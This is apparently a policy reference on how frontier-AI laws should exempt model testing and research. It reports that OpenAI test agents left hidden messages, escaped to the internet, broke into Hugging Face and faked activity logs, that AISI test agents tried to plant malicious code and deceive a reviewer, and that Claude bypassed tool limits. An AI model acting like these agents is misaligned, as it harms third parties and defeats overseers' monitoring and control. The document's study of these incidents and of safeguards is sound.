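Commercial models usually have filters that block requests for help with tasks such as breaking into a network. If a model fails a hacking test with its filters on, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. This matters because a criminal might get past the filters, or steal the model's files and run it without them. Developers also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI (2026) therefore measures its models' maximum hacking ability without the filters used in its public products.

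A law that required developers to keep every safeguard on at all times would prevent these tests. Like the American officials who built parts of weapons to study a threat, testers have to create some danger to measure it. The state laws on frontier models leave some room for such tests because they don't count lending a model mainly for evaluation as deployment.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

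The most serious incident began inside OpenAI and ended in the live systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. OpenAI had permitted neither.
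- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and closed some of the gaps. Hacking tests then resumed, although the people in charge of the response didn't yet understand what the messages meant.
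- From 11 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It didn't know whose.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

The test consisted of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. The break-in that followed did not raise the agents' scores. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold.

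Around 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI, but OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

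Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test nine days after it began, so Hugging Face's monitoring worked better than OpenAI's.

### Which safeguards the test needed to do without

OpenAI had to stop the model from refusing to hack in order to measure its hacking ability. But it could have monitored the model without making the tests less accurate, because reading a model's written reasoning doesn't make the model worse at hacking. On many of its training runs, OpenAI already used software that checks this reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't use the software on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is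 somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

The standing instructions that a public model receives are a harder case. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used with ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. Testers might be reluctant to use them because they could also change how hard the model tries at the task.

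An exemption for evaluations could therefore excuse missing filters without excusing missing monitoring or poor isolation. OpenAI has since required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

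### Incidents at other testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

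In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. Errors in the instructions also made some tasks look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly described tasks too.

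The third incident resulted from a mistake by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but it had set up the test wrongly and they did. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. Irregular paused the tests, and the people affected were notified.

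These cases give little support to a status test that exempts public institutes but not companies, because it would not have addressed AISI's open internet connection. Requiring live monitoring of each test would have addressed the weakness at both OpenAI and AISI.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases of unintended model behaviour, which it considered much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude had run commands on a server it should not have controlled, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal.

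*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. But some of the disclosed behaviour happened while staff were using Claude for ordinary work. An exemption for evaluations shouldn't cover that use, even if the same model does the same thing on the same website.

### Whether a report would have been due

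The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied in July. Both will require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly define such an incident in the same four ways:

| What counts as an incident | What happened in July | Would a report have been due? |
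|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near that level | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents hid messages and falsified records | Arguably |

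The third row is the most surprising. Hundreds of agents left their test environment and broke into another company, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but the definition also requires an injury.

The case for a report therefore depends on deception. According to Mission Local, the non-profit evaluator METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception, although a lawyer could dispute whether the agents meant to mislead OpenAI.

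OpenAI might also have claimed the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording in New York and Illinois is narrower and excludes only a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI could reply that getting past security is part of hacking. But OpenAI itself described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which makes that reply hard to defend.

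The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the most debatable. The agents attacked a company without human direction, which is close to one of the dangers both laws list, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the stolen data was limited, and OpenAI shut away the research model responsible. A cautious developer would have filed a report, though there was a respectable case for not filing one.

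The deadline is also uncertain. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, it had until 23 July. If the case for reporting depended on the falsified logs, the 72 hours might not have started until someone found them.

California's law was already in force, and the state decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack.

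By late July, officials would have learned little from a report that OpenAI hadn't already published, but an earlier report would have been much more useful. If developers had to report whenever a model in training or testing reached the internet without permission, officials could have learned about the agents in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. This rule would also produce many reports of trivial events, so it would need to allow a shorter report for incidents that the developer contained immediately.

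Outside testing further complicates the duty, because both laws require the developer to report incidents involving its models even if someone else ran the test. AISI detected its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, so OpenAI could not have reported it earlier. The EcoHealth grant had the same weakness, because the laboratory saw the results first but the grant holder had to report them. The definition would probably have excluded AISI's incident anyway, because the agents deceived outsiders, not the developer.

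In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, a year after lobbying against the state's law. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could create a "moat" around established companies, but accepted that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is weaker if the duty applies only above the existing $500 million revenue threshold, since start-ups would be exempt until their revenue passed it.

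### Who tests the models, and on what terms

AISI runs on public money. METR's stated policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Irregular is a business, and developers are its natural customers. A developer that dislikes a test report can punish Irregular more easily than it can punish AISI or METR, because it can hire someone else next time.

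All of them still depend on developers for access. AISI can switch off a model's filters only because the developer treats it as a trusted partner, and the developer could withdraw that status even if AISI's public budget is secure.

The inquiry into the July incident shows how much these terms matter. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the agents' behaviour. The two groups looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs OpenAI saw in May and its discovery of the attack on 19 July. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said that the researchers "did a good job" but that their report contained little about the company's own failures.

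There were reasons to limit the work, since a study of model behaviour needs different skills from a security review, and OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help with the security review. But METR did not gain control over which questions it could ask by refusing payment. A rule on independent testing should therefore require evaluators to publish their terms of access as well as their funding, and let them report any question the developer ruled out.

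### Illinois's audit rule and licensed verifiers

Illinois has the most detailed rule on independence, which bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result. The rule applies to yearly audits of a company's compliance, not to tests of its models. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has at least 90 days before the duty to hire an auditor begins.

The auditor must have technical experts in frontier model safety and must get access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the rules and disclose the staff's conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the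 report.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the other party clearly counts, and an ordinary audit fee can't, because that would rule out every paid auditor. A firm that earns most of its income by testing the same developer's models under separate contracts is a harder case. Its audit fee doesn't depend on the result, but an unfavorable result could lead the developer to end the other contracts. Free computing credits raise the same question to a lesser degree. A regulator could settle many of these cases by capping the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer and its affiliates.

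The rule also doesn't cover the people who test models before release. Developers must report how much outside evaluators took part, but the evaluators don't have to meet any standard of independence. A company could hire a strict, independent auditor to review its paperwork and still use a firm it partly owns to test whether its model can help make a weapon.

The Great American AI Act, the draft bill in Congress, would use licensed verifiers. A licensing body can set entry standards and remove a verifier that approves everyone. Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence" and leaves the developer to find an auditor who has it. But licensing alone doesn't determine who chooses the verifier. If a developer may pick any licensed firm, the most lenient firm could get the most work while staying just strict enough to keep its licence. The government could remove that incentive by assigning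 and paying the verifiers itself, and Illinois could do the same with its auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the developer's staff to speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the two sides' conflicting accounts of why.

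OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to study the July incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged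 open disagreement inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. But whichever account is right, employees may well hesitate the next time an evaluator asks them for a document.

Illinois's new whistleblower protections would help only a little in a case like this. They cover staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. A separate change to the state's employment law protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI Act, and doesn't specify to whom. But most of what an evaluator needs to know, such as how a test was set up, isn't a violation. A developer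 and an evaluator could instead agree in writing which staff may answer questions and what they may share, so that they have a rule to refer to in a dispute about confidentiality.

### A ban on industry money, tried on one trial

The simplest way to keep evaluators independent would be to bar them from taking AI industry money. A large trial of AI help in biology is a good test of that idea, because an industry body helped pay for it.

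Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using harmless materials. Half had the internet, and the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

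The models may still have helped. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and a combined analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and users both improve.

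The funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work against pandemics. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the three companies whose models the participants used. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

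Whether a ban would have stopped the trial depends on how the drafter words it:

- A ban on money from developers alone would probably have let the trial go ahead unchanged, because the Forum is a separate body. Any company could then avoid the ban by giving through its trade association.
- A ban that also covered industry associations would have removed the Forum's share. The trial could have continued only if Sentinel Bio or someone else had made up the difference. A smaller trial would have been even less able to detect an effect.
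- A ban on all industry support, including help in kind, could have stopped it altogether. Testing commercial models without their filters normally needs the developers' cooperation.

So a ban strict enough to be hard to evade might have deprived the public of the largest trial of its kind. The funders still had an interest in the result, since a finding that AI gives novices little help is convenient for the companies that sell it. The trial's method was the best protection against bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, an independent statistician assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues also reported the signs of a modest benefit, which they could have played down to please the industry.

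The funders' seats on the advisory board are harder to defend. A board that can authorise publication can presumably also withhold it, and a funder's vote may carry more weight than the others. Papers on hazardous biology do need checking before publication, but biosecurity experts with no tie to the funders could do that. A rule could let industry bodies pay for such trials if they disclose the amount and have no say over whether the results are published.

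## A draft exemption tried on one example

The exemption below is this reference's proposal, and no legislature has considered it. It is written for a law like Illinois's, with duties for the developers of frontier models and a regulator to enforce them. Most of the clauses address a failure in an earlier case, and every clause has a drawback.

### The draft clauses

> Clause 1. Covered research. Anyone may rely on this exemption to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, security flaws or bias, to train or alter a model in order to study how models work, or to build or check a dataset for such research. The design and scale of the work must be reasonable for research aims that the researcher wrote down before starting.

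The draft exemption is mainly an activity test, so a company, a university and a freelance tester qualify on the same terms. A status test would not have prevented the incidents of July 2026. But any list of activities goes out of date, and a new kind of research would have no exemption until the regulator added it.

> Clause 2. Limited relief. The exemption lifts only the duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to hire a yearly auditor. Anyone who runs a model for the project, including a contractor, must keep it from reaching outside systems without permission, monitor it, and tell the regulator within 72 hours if it escapes these limits, even if nobody is harmed. Nobody may release a model before testing it for dangerous abilities, or a dataset before searching it for known illegal material.

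OpenAI's hacking tests required turning off the filters, but the monitoring could have stayed on. The draft exemption requires contractors to report directly, to avoid a delay like the one in the EcoHealth case. Monitoring takes equipment and staff, but a report of an escape that the researcher contained immediately could be a few lines long.

> Clause 3. Registration. A researcher must register a project 30 days before it starts if it will train or alter a model whose total training exceeds 10^26 operations, run such a model with its safeguards off, or work on a hazard that the regulator has listed, such as the design of viruses. The regulator may object during those 30 days.

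Without a register, officials may learn about dangerous work only by chance, as they did in Reedley. The hazard list is necessary because a small biological model could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Registration delays urgent work by a month. A thief could also use the register to find targets, so the regulator would have to keep parts of it secret.

> **Clause 4. Funders.** The registration must name every source of money, computing time, model access, data or staff, traced back to whoever first supplied it. Each funder must confirm in writing what it will receive. The regulator publishes the names.

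Kneschke had to rely on job titles and an old chat to argue about LAION's backers because he couldn't see its contracts. Written confirmation from the funder also prevents a researcher from hiding a deal alone, as Kogan might have done on an application form. Some donors prefer to stay anonymous and would give their money to something else.

> Clause 5. Equal access. A project loses the exemption if a funder gets the results, model or data earlier or on better terms than other qualified users, or decides whether the researcher publishes. A funder may still take up to 30 days to check a draft paper for patentable inventions or its own secrets, and a researcher may still privately warn a developer about a flaw in its model.

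Unlike the EU's copyright rule, this clause applies even if the funder has no decisive influence over the laboratory. The phrase "qualified users" lets a laboratory restrict dangerous data to people with secure systems, as long as it treats them all alike. This clause will probably cost universities the most funding, because companies often pay for a head start.

> Clause 6. Duties of recipients. Anyone who buys, licenses, downloads or otherwise receives a model or dataset made under this exemption takes on the duties in clause 2. Before using it for anything except exempt research, the recipient must also meet every duty it would have owed as the maker. The laboratory must hand over the records the recipient needs to do this.

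This wording covers licences and downloads, unlike the transfer clause in New York's 2025 bill. A start-up would only have to do what the law requires of small developers. The regulator could never check everyone who downloads an open model, and in practice it would enforce the clause against companies that sell products.

> Clause 7. Anti-avoidance. A company counts as the developer of a model, wherever the model is trained, if it supplied at least a quarter of the project's money and computing and either directed the work or got better access than clause 5 allows. The regulator must judge the whole arrangement, from the first payment to the first commercial use, and treat the company's affiliates and anyone acting with it as part of the company. A company that disclosed the arrangement at registration pays half the penalty.

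This clause closes the gap that the American state laws leave for non-profits that depend on one company's money. The two conditions do not affect ordinary sponsored research. The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, and a company could avoid a developer's duties by stopping at 24%, but the project would still lose its exemption if the company got the results early.

> Clause 8. Expiry. A registration lasts two years. To renew it, the researcher must report what the project has done and published. The whole exemption ends after five years unless the legislature renews it after a public review.

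This clause is modeled on the three-year limit on American copyright exemptions. Renewal would be a nuisance for doctoral students, whose projects usually last longer than two years, and the five-year review would give companies a new chance to lobby for a weaker exemption.

### How a regulator can judge purpose

The requirement that design and scale be reasonable for the stated aims comes from a 2014 judgment on whaling. Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) had agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. The whaling convention still let a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the permit holder could sell the meat.

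Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and replaced it in 2005 with a larger one, JARPA II, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a public-benefit foundation that the government had subsidised. The institute might well have passed a status test. Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in 2010.

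In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Japan at first argued before the International Court of Justice that the government issuing a permit was best placed to evaluate the research, and that judges should step in only if its decision was arbitrary or in bad faith. The judges held that the purpose of the whaling "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They also rejected Australia's definition of scientific research, which required peer review and allowed killing whales only if no other method would work. They offered no definition of their own, but asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and expected Japan to explain why they were.

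The judges considered seven features of the programme. The findings here come from the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014). The last column of the table adapts each feature to AI.

| Feature | Finding on JARPA II | Question about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | No evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods would work | Would an existing model answer the question? |
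| Scale | About twice as many minke whales as before, for largely the same aims | Why does the study need this much computing? |
| How Japan set the numbers | Little analysis to justify them | How did the team choose the model's size? |
| Plan and practice | A target of 850 minke whales, but a catch of 103 in 2012–13 and no change of plan | Did the team run the experiments it registered? |
| Time frame | No end date | When will the project finish? |
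| Output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the stated aims, after about 3,600 minke whales | What has the team published? |
| Cooperation | Little work with related projects | Have other researchers used the model? |

The Court held by twelve votes to four that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, but that the permits were not "for purposes of" such research. It ordered Japan to revoke them.

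The judges held that the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra ones to raise money. They didn't have to prove that Japan had a secret commercial motive. They accepted that officials may have several motives, and that selling meat to fund research doesn't by itself disqualify a programme.

An AI regulator could reason the same way. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how models store facts, and a model trained with 10^24 operations would be enough to find out. The regulator could refuse to exempt a run 100 times larger without needing to know who hopes to sell the result.

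The Court could look back over several seasons of catches and publications, but a regulator would have only a plan to examine before a training run starts. It would have to rely on the first three questions at registration and leave most of the others for the renewal two years later, when a company might already be using the model.

### What Japan did next

Japan agreed to abide by the judgment, then designed a new programme. The target fell to 333 minke whales a year from the old programme's maximum of 935, according to Mongabay's *Expert panel rebukes Japan's new whaling proposal* (2015). The plan also had an end date and a review after six years. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that only dead whales could provide the age data it needed, and that it had limited the sample to the number necessary to estimate the age at which the whales mature.

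These changes answered several of the Court's criticisms on paper. But the IWC's expert panel concluded that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales, Mongabay reported.

Australia could not easily take the new programme back to court. On 6 October 2015, Japan wrote to the United Nations to change the terms on which it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, according to *A statement against the departure of research whaling fleets* (2015) by IKAN, a Japanese campaign group. Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) reports that the new terms excluded disputes about whaling.

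According to the Institute of Cetacean Research, the programme ran until the 2018–19 season and stopped early because Japan left the IWC. The institute adds that the programme's main aim was to prepare for sustainable commercial whaling. Japan now hunts whales commercially in its own waters. In August 2026 a new factory ship visited Hakata port to encourage local people to eat whale meat (Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026)).

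The judgment cut the planned catch by almost two-thirds but didn't end the whaling. Japan also learned from it what a permit application should contain, and a company's lawyers would learn just as quickly. A regulator that asks why a model has to be so large will soon receive well-written answers, so it needs scientists who can tell whether those answers are true.

### The economic-substance rule in US tax law

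The whaling test helps a regulator decide whether work is research, but it is less useful when the research is genuine and a company has arranged the contracts so that nobody owes a duty. American tax law has long dealt with such arrangements.

US courts can deny a tax benefit even when a transaction meets the literal requirements of the tax code, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains. Congress added this doctrine to the code in 2010. Where it applies, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a business purpose other than tax, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A company that fails either part owes the tax and a penalty of 20%, or 40% if it didn't properly disclose the transaction. Good faith is no defence to this penalty, which the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's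 *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) describes as strict liability. The draft exemption copies the idea of a lower penalty for disclosure.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the rule to Liberty Global, a telecommunications group that had restructured itself to exploit a gap in the 2017 tax law. The group lost a $2.4 billion deduction and had to pay the 40% penalty, according to the National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026). The majority judged the plan as a whole, even though some of its steps may have been basic business transactions (Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*). One of the three judges dissented, and in June the group asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million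 Tax Refund Appeal* (2026).

Rosenberg (2019) points out in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* that what a court treats as "the transaction" can decide such a case. Research funding has the same problem. A gift to a non-profit, a contract with a university and a licence for a company each look ordinary on their own, but together they can move a training run from a company that would owe duties to a laboratory that doesn't. The draft therefore requires the regulator to look at everything between the first payment and the first commercial use.

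The draft leaves out the tax rule's motive test because the share of funding, control of the work and early access are easier to prove. It uses a fixed share of funding because the tax rule is hard to predict. The tax statute applies the doctrine wherever it is "relevant", and the law firm Davis Polk complains that the Liberty Global ruling gives little useful guidance on when it is relevant. Companies can more easily structure their funding to stay under a fixed share, but a university's lawyer can tell a professor whether a grant is safe to accept.

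Officials also have to be willing to use a rule like this. Until 2022, staff at the US tax agency needed an executive's approval to invoke the doctrine. Its use appears to have risen since the agency dropped that requirement, according to *Codified Economic Substance*, by the accounting firm Crowe.

### One project under four sets of rules

Suppose a software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has never trained a frontier model. It gives a non-profit $40 million and computing time worth another $30 million, but appoints none of the non-profit's trustees. The non-profit hires a laboratory at a private university with $3 billion in revenue to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The laboratory wants to learn how the model's hacking ability develops during training. Nobody else pays for the work, and the company gets the findings and the model six months before anyone else.

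We can compare the rules by placing the university in New York, then Illinois, then France. We assume the work starts in 2028 because Illinois's duties on safety frameworks and audits begin that January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|
| New York | The university is exempt if the work is academic research, and the company probably owes nothing. |
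| Illinois | The university owes a large developer's duties, and the company probably owes nothing. |
| EU | The training is exempt, but the company probably owes a provider's duties once it sells a product built on the model. |
| The draft | The project loses its exemption, and the company owes a large developer's duties. |

In New York and Illinois, an official could argue that the company "initiated" the training or acted in concert with the non-profit. Without that argument, the result depends on facts that have little to do with risk. Illinois would require a safety framework and an audit from this university because its revenue is high. If a college with $200 million in revenue trained the same model, it would be unclear whether anyone had to provide either.

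The EU's rules come closest to the draft because they apply when the product reaches the market. The model is also above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company would have heavy duties. The rules are weakest in the six months before release, because lawyers would disagree about whether the AI Act applied if the company's engineers used the model internally during that time.

Under the draft, the laboratory would first have to explain why it couldn't use a smaller model. It might have a good answer, since some hacking skills may appear only in very large models. But the company's six-month lead breaks the rule on equal access. The company also supplied all the money and computing, so it counts as the developer. The company may keep its early access if it meets the duties it would have had if it had trained the model itself. The laboratory must still contain the model and report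 any escape.

### If everyone gets the results on the same day

If the laboratory instead published its findings as soon as it had them and offered the model to all qualified users on the same terms, the company would have to wait for both like everyone else.

Under the draft, the project keeps its exemption. The company paid for everything, but it neither directed the work nor got better access, so it isn't the developer. If the company or any competitor of similar size later builds a product on the model, it takes on a large developer's duties before release.

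The result in New York doesn't change, because the company still hasn't trained the model. In Illinois, the university must also publish a transparency report if it lets people use the model for purposes other than research on the model itself, because that counts as deploying it. In France, wide distribution could count as placing the model on the market, if a court considered it a commercial activity. Sharing the model with everyone could therefore create more work for the university than lending it to one company for evaluation.

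Same-day access wouldn't help the company if it had chosen the training data to suit its next product, because it would then have directed the work and would count as the developer. The laboratory also couldn't post the model's weights online for anyone to download without first testing the model for dangerous abilities. A model that hacks well should go only to users who can contain it.

### A lighter track for small projects

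Universities could reasonably object that all this is too much for a professor with four doctoral students. Most academic projects are far below 10^26 operations and involve no listed hazard, so the draft needs one more clause:

> Clause 9. Small projects. A project below the levels in clause 3 needs no registration. The researcher keeps a one-page record of the aims, funders and safeguards, and shows it to the regulator on request. Testing a released model through its public interface counts as a small project unless it involves a listed hazard.

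The student who tests whether a chatbot will write fake bank emails and the group that trains a small model to see how it stores facts would each fill in one page and start the same afternoon. Both would still have to follow the equal-access rules, because otherwise a company could split a large project into twenty small ones. The regulator should also add up the computing used by projects that share a funder and an aim.

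The clause doesn't help a small laboratory that does hazardous work. Three researchers who want to study virus design still need a secure computing system, and until a government provides a shared one, some good researchers won't be able to do this work. The exemption also wouldn't stop a developer from closing the student's account. Preventing that would take a separate safe harbour.

### Lost funding, scientific judgment and work abroad

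The opinion piece in amNewYork warned that New York's 2025 bill could disrupt partnerships between universities and industry. The equal-access clause would disrupt some of them, because a company that pays $5 million for a six-month lead may offer much less, or nothing, for results that its competitors get on the same day.

The draft still allows industry funding. The 2025 trial of AI help in biology could have kept its industry funding if the funders had given up their seats on the board that authorised publication. Companies may still buy exclusive research if they accept the ordinary duties. Universities would lose the money that companies pay mainly to avoid those duties, and probably some money given for legitimate reasons. Nobody knows how much of each there is, so the five-year review should try to measure both.

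*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* supports the objection that regulators can't judge science. It argues that evaluating the design of a whaling programme was a job for the IWC's Scientific Committee, not the Court. It also argues that it made little sense to call the work scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. The majority said it was judging only whether the programme fitted Japan's aims, not the scientific merit of those aims. That distinction is sound but narrower than it looks, because someone has to understand a study to decide whether it needs 850 whales or 10^26 operations.

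A regulator would therefore need a panel of scientists with no ties to the applicant or its competitors. The IWC's committee is a poor example to follow. Its views don't bind governments, and it generally doesn't adopt the majority's opinion when its members disagree, according to the International Court of Justice. An AI panel should vote, publish its reasons and make decisions that bind the applicant unless a court overturns them. It would still make mistakes, and finding members would be difficult because many of the people who know how to train frontier models work for the companies that make them.

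Finally, research could move elsewhere. The amNewYork piece predicted that developers and investors would go to less restrictive states. Under the draft, moving would achieve little for products, because a company that pays for and directs a training run counts as the developer wherever the laboratory is. Few companies could give up the markets these laws cover. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois a de facto national standard, since developers operate nationwide.

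The answer is weaker for the research itself. If a laboratory moves to a country with no rules, the regulator can't make it monitor its tests, and a model that escapes there can attack computers anywhere. The draft also doesn't cover a model that an independent foreign laboratory trains with its own money and later sells to an American company. A legislature could extend the duties on recipients to imported models, but a domestic exemption can't make a foreign laboratory safe. That would take an agreement between governments, and governments can leave such agreements, as Japan left the IWC.
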